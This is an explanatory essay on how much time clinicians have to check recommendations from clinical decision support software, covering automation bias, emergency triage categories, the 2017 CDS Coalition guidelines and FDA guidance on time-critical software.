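# Time to reflect in the human oversight of automated medical recommendations, and how urgency limits it

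## What checking an automated recommendation involves, and how urgency limits it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It includes pop-ups about drug allergies as well as programs that rank possible diagnoses or draft treatment plans. Older systems follow written rules that a clinician can trace line by line. Many newer ones use statistical patterns found in the records of past patients, which makes them much harder to follow. Most of these tools leave the decision to a clinician, and regulators and hospitals rely on that clinician to notice when the software is wrong. Checking takes time, and a clinician has far less of it when a patient's heart has stopped than when a patient has come about a mole.

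### The steps of a check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as medical devices and does not regulate the rest. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), includes the example of a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. Suppose such a program recommends ciprofloxacin for a 70-year-old man with a kidney infection. What would the doctor have to do to check the recommendation?

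She would start by checking the inputs, because the program worked from the medical record, which may be wrong or incomplete. If an out-of-hours clinic gave him the same drug three weeks ago and never sent a letter, the program did not count that course, even though recent use makes resistant bacteria more likely.

Next she would find out why the program chose this drug over the alternatives. It may have followed the local guideline for kidney infections, or it may have avoided the usual drug because of the recent hospital stay. She needs to see the reason to judge whether it applies to him.

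Then she would check whether the recommendation suits the patient, including anything the program didn't take into account. Ciprofloxacin belongs to a class of drugs that can damage tendons, especially in older people, and a line in his old notes mentions a torn tendon during an earlier course of a related drug. Only then would she accept, change or reject the advice. Here she would reject it, even if every input was correct and the guideline was sound.

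The FDA wants manufacturers to supply much of what these steps require. According to the CITI Program, a training provider, the agency recommends that the software or its labelling list the inputs and the quality of data they need, summarise how the manufacturer developed and tested the algorithm, and indicate whether the test data represent the intended patients. It also recommends that the output show missing or odd inputs and the patient-specific factors behind the result. The doctor can use the list of inputs to work out what the program left out, which in this case was tendons.

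Independent review means that a clinician checks the basis of an automated recommendation herself. The phrase comes from US law. According to the statutory text reproduced by Innolitics, the software must let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations so that she does not "rely primarily" on them.

Approving an output is different from checking it, though both can leave the same record. A doctor who reads "ciprofloxacin", finds it plausible and clicks "accept" within three seconds is answerable for the decision but has not reviewed the recommendation. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes the difference as a continuum of reliance. At one end, the clinician works out the possible explanations herself before she looks at the system's answer, weighs that answer alongside everything else she knows, and looks into the reason if the two differ. At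 the other, the output anchors her judgment, and she settles disagreements by deferring to it. Sánchez does not claim to have observed two types of clinician. Most real checks, such as a glance at the dose and the allergy list, probably fall somewhere in between.

Doctors need relevant knowledge as well as time to check a recommendation. Sánchez cites research in which knowledge gaps contributed to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases did, and training aimed only at those biases had inconsistent benefits. A doctor who doesn't know that ciprofloxacin can harm tendons could spend ten minutes reviewing a recommendation for the drug and still accept it.

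### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the doctor prescribes ciprofloxacin despite the torn tendon. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, if somebody typed the man's penicillin allergy into the wrong field, no warning appears when the doctor switches him to a penicillin, and she takes the missing warning as a sign that the drug is safe.

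Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that the danger of a silent system needs its own name, and they propose "AI Omission Trust". They reserve "automation bias" for cases in which there is a recommendation to evaluate, a narrower use than the one above. In their thought experiment, a program reads chest X-rays and finds 95% of lung nodules, and the hospital requires radiologists to record their own opinion before they see a finding that the program has flagged. This rule guards against commission errors, but it doesn't apply to the 5% of nodules that the program misses, because the program doesn't flag them.

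The argument is conceptual and has no data behind it, and the gap exists partly because of how the rule works. A radiologist who had to record her own reading of every film before seeing any output would have a fair chance of finding the nodules that the software missed. But she would have to read every film in full, and many hospitals buy such software to reduce that work. Still, the basic point holds for all decision support. The four steps begin with a recommendation, so when the system produces none, the only protection is an assessment that the clinician would have made anyway.

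Lack of time probably makes over-reliance worse. The FDA holds that the risk of automation bias rises when clinicians have too little time to consider other information, according to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026*, a legal commentary. For this reason, the agency says that software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not defined which decisions are time-critical. A three-part test in industry guidelines from 2017 already included time to reflect, meaning the time a clinician has to review a recommendation before having to decide.

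### How long a patient can wait

Acuity is how soon a patient must receive treatment to avoid harm. Emergency departments in Australia sort patients by acuity using the Australasian Triage Scale, which also formed the basis of the main British and Canadian scales. A trained nurse or doctor assesses each arrival and assigns one of five categories. *Policy on the Australasian Triage Scale* (2023), from the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine (ACEM), allows two to five minutes for this. It also sets a maximum wait for each category and the share of patients who should start treatment within that time. The clinical examples below come from the *Australasian Triage Scale* (2024), published by the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, and the category names come from the commission's *Primary survey findings and triage categories*.

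| Category | Maximum wait | Target share on time | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, immediate | none | 100% | cardiac arrest, prolonged seizure |
| 2, emergency | 10 minutes | 80% | acute stroke, suspected sepsis in an unstable patient, very severe pain |
| 3, urgent | 30 minutes | 75% | suspected sepsis in a stable patient, moderate shortness of breath |
| 4, semi-urgent | 60 minutes | 70% | sprained ankle, swollen hot joint |
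| 5, non-urgent | 120 minutes | 70% | small graze, repeat prescription |

The Aristotle Metadata Registry, which publishes definitions for health data, defines "immediate" as two minutes or less for statistical purposes. According to an older copy of the scale's guidelines from the RNZCGP, New Zealand's college of general practitioners, the descriptions of categories 1 to 4 are based on the assumption that waiting beyond the limit may affect the outcome, while the limit for category 5 is only a standard of service.

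These figures set the latest moment at which care should begin, not the time available for thinking. A stroke patient's ten minutes also have to cover waiting and at least the start of an examination. In category 1, and often in category 2, staff assess and treat the patient at the same time, so there is no natural pause between advice and action in which a doctor might go through an old medication list.

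Acuity also doesn't measure how busy the doctor is. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024) tells nurses to ignore crowding when they choose a category, because the category describes the patient. Time to reflect depends on the doctor's workload as well. A man with a grazed knee can safely wait two hours, but if thirty people are in the waiting room, the doctor who sees him may have only ninety seconds to check the software's recommendation.

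### Severity is a different thing

The triage kit separates urgency from severity, which it defines by how far the body's organs and functions have gone wrong, and notes that a patient of low urgency may still be severely ill. Very severe pain from any cause is urgent even when it doesn't threaten life. It puts a patient in category 2, the same category as stroke, because leaving someone in that state is inhumane.

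Device regulators have drawn the distinction less clearly. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) proposes grading medical software by the impact of its information. The grade depends on what the information is for (to treat or diagnose, to drive the next step in care, or only to inform) and on the patient's situation, for which the forum defines three levels.

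A situation is critical when accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. In a serious situation, the disease progresses at a moderate pace and is often curable. Accuracy matters mainly to avoid unnecessary procedures such as a biopsy, or timely action matters to limit lasting damage. Non-serious situations involve slow, predictable conditions that need only minor treatment. Software that diagnoses or treats in a critical situation is in category IV, the highest.

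Time is one of several factors in these definitions. IMDRF writes that in critical situations the disease is sometimes time-critical in a way that could affect "the user's ability to reflect on the output information". Serious situations are normally less urgent, so the user can detect erroneous recommendations. The forum had therefore recognized the connection between urgency and oversight by 2014, but it treated it as part of a scale of severity.

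Its own examples show the problem with that. Category IV includes a program that reads brain scans in acute stroke, where doctors must quickly tell a blocked vessel from a bleeding one before they give a clot-dissolving drug. It also includes a program that judges whether a skin lesion is malignant. Both diseases can kill, but a dermatologist who doubts the program has time to look again, ask a colleague, or take a biopsy and wait days for the laboratory. A doctor treating a stroke can't wait that long. The only sign of this difference in the text is that the stroke case "is time sensitive" and the skin case "may be". Even the entry for a program that predicts colorectal cancer risk to help plan prevention notes that the condition may be time-critical. Grouping these cases is defensible for ranking software by the damage its errors could do, but it gives little help in judging whether a doctor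 can catch an error before it does harm.

IMDRF later gave timing its own heading in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), which lists questions for assessing risk, including whether the user has adequate time to review the basis of the output. Its example is software that searches health records for people with prediabetes, an early marker of diabetes, and presents those above a risk threshold for follow-up tests. IMDRF classes the output as routine and non-urgent, finds that clinicians have adequate time to review it, and concludes that the software's risks may be lower overall than in an urgent setting. However, the software does not show clinicians the patients below the threshold, so omission errors can occur even when there is plenty of time for review, and some of these patients may come to harm years later.

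Because severity doesn't reliably indicate how soon a patient needs treatment, it helps to sort decisions by time alone. From here on, "immediate" means that a patient needs treatment within minutes, "urgent" means within hours, and "non-urgent" means that treatment can wait for days or longer. These categories are broader than the triage labels, in which "urgent" means within half an hour and "non-urgent" within two hours, because everyone on that scale has already come to an emergency department. Stroke is immediate, while prediabetes and the suspicious mole are non-urgent, even though the mole may turn out to be deadly. Some conditions, such as sepsis, straddle a boundary, since the triage scale allows ten minutes for an unstable patient and thirty for a stable one.

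### When a check is worth the delay

A small calculation shows how the same check can help one patient and hurt another. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. Take one unit of harm to be one extra day in hospital. A check pays when

(chance the advice is wrong) × (chance the check catches it) × (harm avoided) > (harm per minute of delay) × (minutes).

Suppose the software is wrong for 10% of patients, a five-minute check catches half of those errors, and each error caught saves 20 units. The check then gains an average of 0.10 × 0.50 × 20 = 1.0 unit per patient. A fifteen-minute check that catches 70% of the errors gains 1.4 units. The harm from the delay depends on how fast the patient is getting worse.

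| Harm per minute of delay | Cost of 5 minutes (gain 1.0) | Cost of 15 minutes (gain 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 units | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 units | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 units | 2.5 | 7.5 |

For the patient whose condition worsens most slowly, both checks are worth doing, and the long one is better, with a net gain of 1.1 compared with 0.9 for the short one. At 0.1 units a minute, the short check still has a net gain of 0.5, while the long one has a small net loss. At 0.5 units a minute, neither is worth doing, and the doctor would do better on average to immediately follow the software or her own first judgment, whichever is more often right.

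As urgency rises, a long check stops being worthwhile well before a short one does. The extra ten minutes of the long check add only 0.4 units of benefit, so they are worthwhile only where each minute of delay does less than 0.04 units of harm. The five-minute check is worthwhile below 0.2 units of harm a minute. For the patient whose condition is changing fastest, a check that caught half the errors would have to take less than two minutes to do more good than harm.

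The software's error rate matters just as much. If it were wrong for 30% of patients like this one, the five-minute check would gain 3.0 units and be worth doing even at the fastest rate of decline. If it were wrong for 1%, the gain would shrink to 0.1, which would only match the loss from waiting even in the patient declining most slowly. A doctor cannot work out the error rate at the bedside, so somebody has to measure it beforehand in patients of the same kind.

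In the model, treatment waits for the check, but often it doesn't have to. In the most urgent triage categories, assessment and treatment happen at the same time, so a colleague can read the notes while the doctor treats the patient. Part of a check can also wait until treatment has begun. The man with the kidney infection could have his first dose of an antibiotic while the doctor looks into whether a full course suits him, though the doctor has to check for an allergy first. A check made during treatment adds little or no delay, so it can be worthwhile even when the patient has only minutes.

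A heavy workload weakens the case for checking. Suppose that ten other people are waiting for the same doctor and that each loses 0.02 units a minute. Her five-minute check then causes them a combined loss of 1.0 unit, in addition to the 0.1 lost by her own patient, and a check that seemed clearly worthwhile does slightly more harm than good. A large number of recommendations has the same effect over a shift, since checking forty at five minutes each takes three hours and twenty minutes.

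A doctor who has five minutes to check a recommendation cannot always give it five minutes of attention. Born, Schwarz and colleagues, in *The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making* (2024), list interruptions, distractions, multitasking and time pressure among the sources of error in emergency care. Their review of 83 studies of information systems in emergency departments found that the timing of information matters a good deal. Of 18 systems that sent automatic alerts before doctors had reached a diagnosis, 12 showed no benefit. After the diagnosis, alerts about unnecessary scans improved results in 16 of 17 studies, and alerts about drug choice or dose did so in all 11.

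Born and colleagues attribute this to information overload, because early on doctors are taking in so much that they do not respond to alerts. The comparison is loose, because the early alerts dealt with different problems, and the ones that failed to improve adherence to guidelines proposed several actions at once, while the successful ones proposed a single action. Many of the studies also measured whether doctors did what the alert proposed, not whether they checked it. But if the explanation is right, a doctor may have time for a check and still lack the attention for it.

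The calculation also assumes a constant catch rate of 50%, but time pressure may well lower it. Sánchez notes that working memory holds about four items, which limits how many competing explanations a clinician can weigh in a hurry. Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment in which software recommendations swayed treatment decisions even when the advice was poor, and more strongly under mental load. If haste cut the catch rate to 20%, the five-minute check would gain 0.4 units instead of 1.0, which is less than the 0.5 units lost to delay at 0.1 units a minute.

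Checking can also do harm, because a doctor who reviews a sound recommendation will sometimes reject it. If she rejected 3% of the sound recommendations, and each mistake did the same 20 units of harm, the loss would be 0.90 × 0.03 × 20 = 0.54 units, more than half of what the five-minute check gains.

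## The 2017 industry guidelines that made time to reflect a test

In December 2016 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some clinical decision support software out of the FDA's control. To qualify, the software must, among other criteria, be intended by its manufacturer to allow independent review. This criterion doesn't mention time, but in 2017 an industry group, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, added time to reflect as a test in its voluntary guidelines.

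Bradley Merrill Thompson and Kim Tyrrell-Knott, two lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, led the coalition. It released a draft of the guidelines on 27 April 2017 and the final version on 30 August, according to *CDS Coalition lays out 3 standards for clinical decision support developers* in Becker's Hospital Review. When the draft came out, Becker's Hospital Review reported that the aim was to leave the user "firmly in control" of the decision.

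### What counted as medium risk

The guidelines covered only "medium risk" software. Comstock, in *CDS Coalition drops voluntary guidelines for unregulated clinical decision support software*, quotes the coalition's explanation of the term. According to the coalition, software is high risk, and a matter for the FDA, if, among other things, the user has no reasonable opportunity to review a recommendation and a malfunction could seriously hurt somebody. It is low risk if injury is unlikely whether or not anybody reviews the output. Thompson (2017), in *Why New Guidelines Are the Best Way to Address Medium-Risk CDS Software*, gives the example of a program that adds up the five parts of an Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition.

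Medium-risk software lies in between. Miliard's *Coalition publishes CDS software design guidelines for a post-21st Century Cures Act* describes it as software that analyses a patient's information together with organised medical knowledge, rather than just displaying data, and produces a recommendation a clinician can act on. It also isn't an accessory to a medical device.

The label "medium risk" is a little misleading, because an error in such software could kill. A program that recommends chemotherapy doses might be medium risk if an oncologist has days to review each plan. A program that chose drugs during a cardiac arrest could do similar damage, but it would be high risk because the doctor would have no real chance to review its advice. The coalition's levels depended more directly than the IMDRF's 2014 scale on whether somebody could catch the error.

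### Three conditions that depend on each other

In Healthcare Dive's version, developers who follow the guidelines must answer three questions. Is the software transparent enough for the user to understand and assess the clinical basis of a recommendation? Could the intended user competently make the decision without the software? Will the user have adequate time to reflect before deciding? In Thompson's view, the user can assess a result independently and investigate one that looks wrong only if all three conditions hold.

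A program might recommend a new course of chemotherapy to an oncologist who has a week to decide. If it shows her only the names of the drugs, she can work out her own plan, but she can't tell whether the recommendation is based on something she missed. A newly qualified doctor might have the same week and a full explanation, including the kidney results behind the choice, and still not know whether a specialist would give those results as much weight as the program did. If the patient then reacts badly to an infusion and struggles to breathe, the program might recommend a treatment and explain it in full, but the oncologist would have no time to read the explanation.

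The competence condition is stricter than it looks, because much decision support exists to help people do what they couldn't do alone. For example, a nurse in a remote clinic who couldn't choose an epilepsy drug unaided fails the coalition's test no matter how clear the explanation is or how long she has to read it.

Time is the vaguest of the three conditions. Becker's Hospital Review and Healthcare Dive both report it as "adequate time", and Thompson writes of "sufficient time to carefully think through" the decision. None of them gives a number of minutes or a scale of urgency. Adequate time most naturally means enough time for a proper check. The amount needed therefore depends on the other two conditions, since an expert with a clear explanation will need less.

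Transparency was the hardest condition to meet technically. Machine learning, the method behind the newer pattern-based systems, "does a lousy job" of explaining its conclusions, as Thompson put it in Health Data Management's *Industry group issues its clinical decision support guidelines*. The coalition therefore proposed that developers explain any part of a recommendation that comes from ordinary rules, report how well the algorithm performs, describe the data it learned from, state the association it found as precisely as they can, and show its confidence in the result. A doctor can read about performance and training data once, before using the program. The association and the confidence level appear only with the recommendation, so they have to be quick to read.

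### A disagreement over two drugs

Six days before the coalition released its draft, Thompson (2017), in *How Machine Learning Can Support Clinical Decision-Making*, described a doctor who examines a patient, Ms. Smith, and decides on Drug A. As an extra safeguard, the doctor consults a program, which recommends Drug B. Thompson lists five possible reasons the two differ but doesn't estimate how long each would take to check. The times below are rough guesses. They assume that the doctor has the record open and the patient can answer questions.

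| Reason for Drug B | What the doctor would do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| The record lists an allergy to Drug A | Ask Ms. Smith what happened and find the original entry | 2 minutes |
| Hospital guidelines put Drug B first because it is cheaper | Discuss the cost and the alternatives with her | 5 minutes |
| Recent trials favour Drug B in people with a certain genetic marker | Confirm the marker, read the main trial and judge whether it applies | 30 minutes |
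| The program's database is outdated and lacks Drug A | Look at the list of drugs or the date of the last update | 1 minute |
| Similar patients improved on Drug B, but the program's confidence is only 50% | Read what the association is and how well the program has performed | 10 minutes |

The check takes between one minute and half an hour if the program shows its reason. Otherwise, the doctor has to guess the reason. Working through all five possibilities would take her 48 minutes, if she thought of them all, and she still couldn't confirm the last one because it wouldn't appear in Ms. Smith's record.

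These guesses could easily be off by a factor of two. The spread between them matters more, because a developer has to judge the time condition for a whole product, and the same product can give one recommendation that takes a minute to check and another that takes thirty. With ten minutes available, the doctor could check any one of these reasons except the trial evidence, but a cautious developer would have to plan for the slowest check.

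Ten minutes of reading would tell the doctor how strong the association is, but not why Drug B helped those patients. Thompson replies that much of medicine works like this, and he compares the program to a radiologist who points to a spot on an image and says he has seen it before and it was malignant. The comparison is partly fair, but a colleague can ask the radiologist which cases he has in mind and what else the spot might be.

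The doctor in the example is also more likely to check the advice because she settles on Drug A before she consults the program, so she notices the disagreement and has a reason to look into it. If the program had recommended Drug A as well, she would probably have prescribed it straight away, even if she and the program had both overlooked an allergy. If she had seen Drug B first, she might never have thought of Drug A. Thompson mentions one pressure against overriding the program, which is that a court may second-guess the doctor if she ignores its advice and Ms. Smith does badly. A doctor who has no time to find out the reason for the advice can avoid that risk by following it.

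### More testing when the user cannot check

The developer of a product that failed the test could still go ahead, but in the passage Comstock quotes, the coalition states that taking over the decision "in any substantial way" brings "heightened responsibility for validation". Validation means testing how often the software's output is right, and for which patients. In *Coalition Finalizes Guidelines for the Design of Medium Risk Clinical Decision Support*, Thompson writes that companies should not cross this line casually or without considering the additional validation it may require.

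In the invented figures from the earlier calculation, a program is wrong for 10% of patients and doctors catch half of the errors, so uncorrected errors reach 5% of patients. If doctors have no time to check, the program must be wrong for no more than 5% of patients to keep them equally safe, and someone has to demonstrate that it is. Demonstrating a low error rate takes many test patients. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, for example, a developer needs about 300 test patients without an error.

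It isn't entirely clear how this fits with the definition of high risk. The coalition's scheme puts software under FDA oversight if the user has no chance to review the advice and an error could cause serious injury, and voluntary testing doesn't change that. The extra validation seems meant for a middle group, in which the user can review only part of the basis for the advice or the possible harm is more limited.

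The law professors Barbara Evans and Pilar Ossorio point out in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software after 21st Century Cures* (2018) that testing before release may also be impossible. Developers can test mammogram software on old images for which other methods have already established whether the woman had cancer. But software that draws on thousands of clinical and genetic details may be used on patients unlike anyone a doctor has seen before, so there is no known right answer to compare with. The best way to validate it may then be to put it into use and follow the patients. Such software is also the hardest for a doctor to check at the bedside, so the coalition's alternative to human review may be weakest where patients most need it.

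### An industry test for an industry exemption

One objection to the test is that companies with an interest in avoiding regulation wrote it. Citeline states this motive in the title of its article, *Industry Issues Guidelines To Head Off Potential CDS Software Regs*. Becker's Hospital Review lists clinical societies, insurers, care providers and patient groups among the members of the coalition that wrote the guidelines, but Health Data Management calls it a group of software developers and device manufacturers. Al-Faruque (2023), in *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*, reports that the coalition formed in 2012, failed to persuade the FDA to exempt transparent software, and then took its case to Congress, which led to the exemption in the Cures Act. The coalition then wrote guidelines that, in Thompson's words, "help demonstrate" that a product falls outside FDA regulation.

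Thompson's principled answer is that governments don't require advance approval for everything dangerous. Power tools injure about 125,000 Americans a year, yet manufacturers don't have to submit new drills to a regulator. He thinks approval makes sense only where the harm could be grave and users can't protect themselves with ordinary care. Doctors can protect their patients if the software is transparent and they have time to think.

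The comparison with power tools is incomplete, though, because a patient depends on the diligence of another person, who may have only ninety seconds. Someone who buys a saw mostly risks injuring himself, and he can read the manual for as long as he likes.

Companies have a practical reason to behave well. Under the Cures Act, the FDA can "clawback" exempt software if it finds that the software may lead to serious injury or death. In a post that Fierce Healthcare quotes, Thompson argues that the FDA is less likely to do this if the industry prevents injuries. He also called the coalition a temporary holdover and was looking for another organisation to keep the guidelines up to date.

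The threat of a clawback works only if the FDA hears about injuries. Without reports, a company could neglect the time condition for years with few consequences. Evans and Ossorio note that exempt software falls outside the agency's usual system for reporting harm, and that contracts for electronic health records commonly include gag clauses that stop hospitals from discussing faults openly. They want the FDA to exempt decision support software only if its developers renounce such clauses.

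The coalition's later conduct gives the objection some support. In September 2022 the FDA made time-critical decisions part of its own policy on which software to regulate. Thompson attacked the addition as going beyond the statute, according to BioWorld. In early 2023 the coalition petitioned the agency to clarify that a time-critical decision would not automatically make software a regulated device, as MedTech Dive reports. This opposition is in tension with the coalition's own test but does not quite contradict it, because in 2017 the coalition accepted FDA regulation only where a lack of review was combined with a risk of serious injury. But when a doctor has only minutes to decide, an error will usually be serious, so the coalition's 2017 test and the FDA's policy differ less in practice than in wording.

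### Judging a manufacturer's intention

Evans and Ossorio question whether anybody can assess the standard set by the law on which the guidelines rest. Congress made the exemption depend on whether the manufacturer intends the software to explain itself to doctors, even if it doesn't succeed.

In practice, they explain, the FDA judges intention largely by what a company states in its labels and advertising, and it has had little success in using evidence of known misuse to prove a different intention. If a company states that doctors can review its recommendations independently, the statement will probably stand, even if the company knows that doctors follow the recommendations blindly or don't understand them. On this reading, a company could avoid regulation just by stating the right intention.

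Evans and Ossorio argue that the FDA doesn't have to accept a manufacturer's implausible claim about what its product is intended to do. The agency could therefore reject a claim about independent review by showing that the software is too opaque for its intended users to understand. It would need a standard for judging this. Evans and Ossorio suggest that experts could list features, such as a limit on the number of variables in an explanation, or that developers could ask a panel of doctors whether the output makes sense to them. They also worried that a strict approach would delay useful software. Evans later petitioned the FDA on free-speech grounds to withdraw its final guidance, according to BioWorld.

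The 2017 guidelines predict that, without a standard, the burden will fall on doctors. Companies will label their products for use with independent review, whether or not such review is possible. A doctor who relies mainly on the software is then using it "off-label", in a way the manufacturer did not recommend. That is legal, and the FDA can't stop it, but liability for an injury generally falls on the doctor.

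The coalition's time condition has the same weakness, because Thompson's version covers software "intended for circumstances" in which the user has enough time. A company may intend a program for a quiet clinic, but a hospital may install it in a crowded emergency department. Evans and Ossorio's argument about the pig concerns opacity, but it also applies to time. If a program is used only for decisions that doctors must make within two minutes, and its explanation takes ten minutes to read, no doctor could review it as the company claims. This would probably be easier to prove than opacity, since the panel of doctors would only need to time the reading.

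## The US rule on software for time-critical decisions

The FDA sets out its reading of the Cures Act in nonbinding guidance. Its final guidance on clinical decision support, issued in September 2022, made urgency a reason to regulate software. In January 2026 the agency changed the legal basis for that position, and it now asks whether the clinician has time to check the advice.

### Four criteria for exemption

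Under the Cures Act, software is not a medical device if it meets all four of the criteria that Covington lists. They all concern what the manufacturer intends:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and guidelines.
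3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not "rely primarily" on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient.

Device law does not cover exempt software, so the company does not have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after it sells the product, as Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Software that fails even one criterion is a device, but the FDA can still choose not to enforce the device requirements, which the agency calls enforcement discretion.

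Much emergency software counts as a device regardless of how much time the doctor has. A program that analyses brain scans to tell a blocked vessel from a bleeding one fails Criterion 1 because it analyses an image. A program that analyses the signal from a heart monitor also fails. The time available matters more in classifying programs that use written records, such as laboratory results, diagnoses and a radiologist's report.

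The FDA's examples give a rough idea of how often this comes up. The current guidance, in Innolitics' transcript, describes 32 kinds of software that remain devices, and the FDA mentions time-critical decisions in 11 of them. Four of the 11 also analyse signals or patterns, and one is for patients, so the exemption wouldn't cover it anyway. In the other six, the FDA's only objections are that the decision is time-critical and that the software gives a specific output or directive. These six include an alarm for sepsis, a program that looks for heart attacks in test reports, and two tools for stroke.

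### How the time rule moved

In 2022 the FDA placed its main statement about time under Criterion 3, which covers recommendations. That text, transcribed in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), excludes software "intended to support time-critical decision-making". The FDA reasoned that such software directs clinicians to take a specific action and substitutes for their judgment.

Suppose a patient is bleeding heavily and a program recommends a drug. The doctor has one minute, so she gives it without considering anything else. In the FDA's 2022 view, the recommendation has worked as an order. But if the program had shown three drugs, with the case for and against each, those would still be recommendations in the ordinary sense, even if she had no time to read them. Thompson's complaint that the agency had gone beyond the statute had some merit in such a case.

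On 6 January 2026 the FDA removed time-critical use from its list of reasons software can fail Criterion 3. National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026), written by Thompson's law firm, counts this among the heaviest edits. According to a separate National Law Review article, the new text still excluded time-critical software under Criterion 3 in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. On 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance with the remaining reference deleted, a change it called a minor correction.

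The guidance now covers time under Criterion 4, on independent review. The most important sentence had been in that part of the guidance since 2022, although Covington describes the point as an addition there. In that sentence, the FDA rejects software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. The 2026 version adds that the FDA considers urgency and the level of automation when it judges whether review is possible. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that this version also moves the discussion of automation bias to Criterion 4.

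Lawyers and consultants disagreed about how much had changed. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* presents the edit as widening what software can do without counting as a device. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, it is wrong to conclude that time-critical software can now be exempt, because several examples still rule it out. Hardian Health is right about the text, since the FDA kept all 11 time-critical examples from 2022 and in most of them changed only "Criterion 3" to "Criterion 3 or 4".

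That wording leaves some confusion because the FDA usually gives two reasons together, the specific output and the urgency, without saying which criterion each one relates to. The FDA is clearest about a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. The program fails Criterion 3 because its user is a patient, and Criterion 4 because the decision is time-critical.

The move still matters because the reason for the exclusion now follows from the words of the statute. Congress required that a clinician be able to review the basis of the advice, which takes time. The move also means that evidence could help settle the dispute, since a developer can measure how long doctors take to check a list of three drugs, but not whether the list is "really" a recommendation.

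The effect of such evidence is less clear, because one sentence in the guidance rules out time-critical software entirely, while another makes urgency a factor the FDA considers. A company whose program takes twenty seconds to check could cite the second sentence and the agency's statement that developers may use other approaches if they enable independent review, but the FDA could cite the first sentence in response.

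More cases also now depend on how much time the doctor has. In 2022 the FDA said that any risk score for a specific disease was a specific output, so a program that produced one failed Criterion 3 however long the doctor had. The agency has since deleted that statement. It has also said that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy does not cover time-critical software, because such software fails Criterion 4.

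### The same software with a shorter deadline

The FDA shows the limits of its leniency by pairing acceptable programs with similar ones that it would continue to regulate. In three of the pairs, the distinction depends at least partly on time.

| Task | FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA continues its oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Predict heart attacks and similar events | Future risk, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Risk in the next 24 hours |
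| Choose a care pathway for back pain | Chronic low back pain | Acute back pain from trauma or another emergency |
| Predict death or complications | 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help plan it | Death during surgery or the hospital stay, to guide immediate escalation of care |

The heart example comes closest to varying only the time a doctor has to decide. Both programs have the same function and could use the same four inputs, so a doctor could find their explanations equally easy to follow. A doctor given an estimate of a man's long-term risk can check his blood pressure readings, look up the study behind the score and discuss treatment at his next appointment. If the program instead warns of an event within 24 hours, she has to decide before he goes home.

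A 24-hour forecast can still leave the doctor some time to reflect. Suppose the program gives her patient a 12% chance of a heart attack in the next day, spread evenly over the 1,440 minutes. The chance of one during a ten-minute check is 12% × 10 ÷ 1,440, or about 0.08% (one patient in 1,200). In practice the risk may be concentrated in the first hour, and the doctor may have other patients to see. Still, she could probably confirm the inputs and think about whether the score suits him. On the levels used here, his case is urgent rather than immediate, so the FDA's "time-critical" seems to cover both levels.

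The doctor would have more trouble checking the program's scientific basis. Weight and smoking affect the heart over years, so she would want good evidence that a score built on them can predict who will fall ill tomorrow. Reading that evidence could take an hour, and she would have to do so before meeting the patient.

In the two back pain examples, the urgency depends on the patient group. Software for chronic pain may recommend either conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon, and a doctor can reconsider a referral the following week. After a car crash, the same choice could concern a patient with pressure on the spinal cord, and the FDA says immediate intervention "may be required". Many people with back pain after a fall don't need it, but a doctor doesn't know which ones until she has examined them, so the FDA regulates software for the whole group.

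The transplant pair is a weaker illustration because the two tools differ in their data as well as their deadlines. The planning tool uses the patient's characteristics and published evidence, while the escalation tool uses near real-time measurements of the body. The FDA treats repeated measurements from a monitoring system as a pattern, so the escalation tool might fail Criterion 1 even if the surgical team had hours to decide.

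### The sepsis alarm and the stroke transfer tool

One of the FDA's examples is software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis (a reaction to infection), from a patient's medical information and sounds an alarm. The agency classes it as a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and the alarm supports a time-critical decision. The classification doesn't depend on how well the alarm performs.

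In the stroke example, a program indicates to a doctor in a smaller hospital whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre for an intervention. It combines a radiologist's written report on the brain scan with information collected on admission. The program passes Criterion 1 because it never analyses the image itself, but it fails because its output is specific and the decision is urgent.

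A doctor could check this output more easily than many non-urgent ones. If the algorithm is a short score, she can add up the points herself in under a minute. She can also ask a colleague to call the ambulance, then review the reasons before it arrives. The FDA doesn't take either possibility into account. But it has reason to be cautious, because a long transfer is hard to reverse and a patient sent to the wrong hospital loses time.

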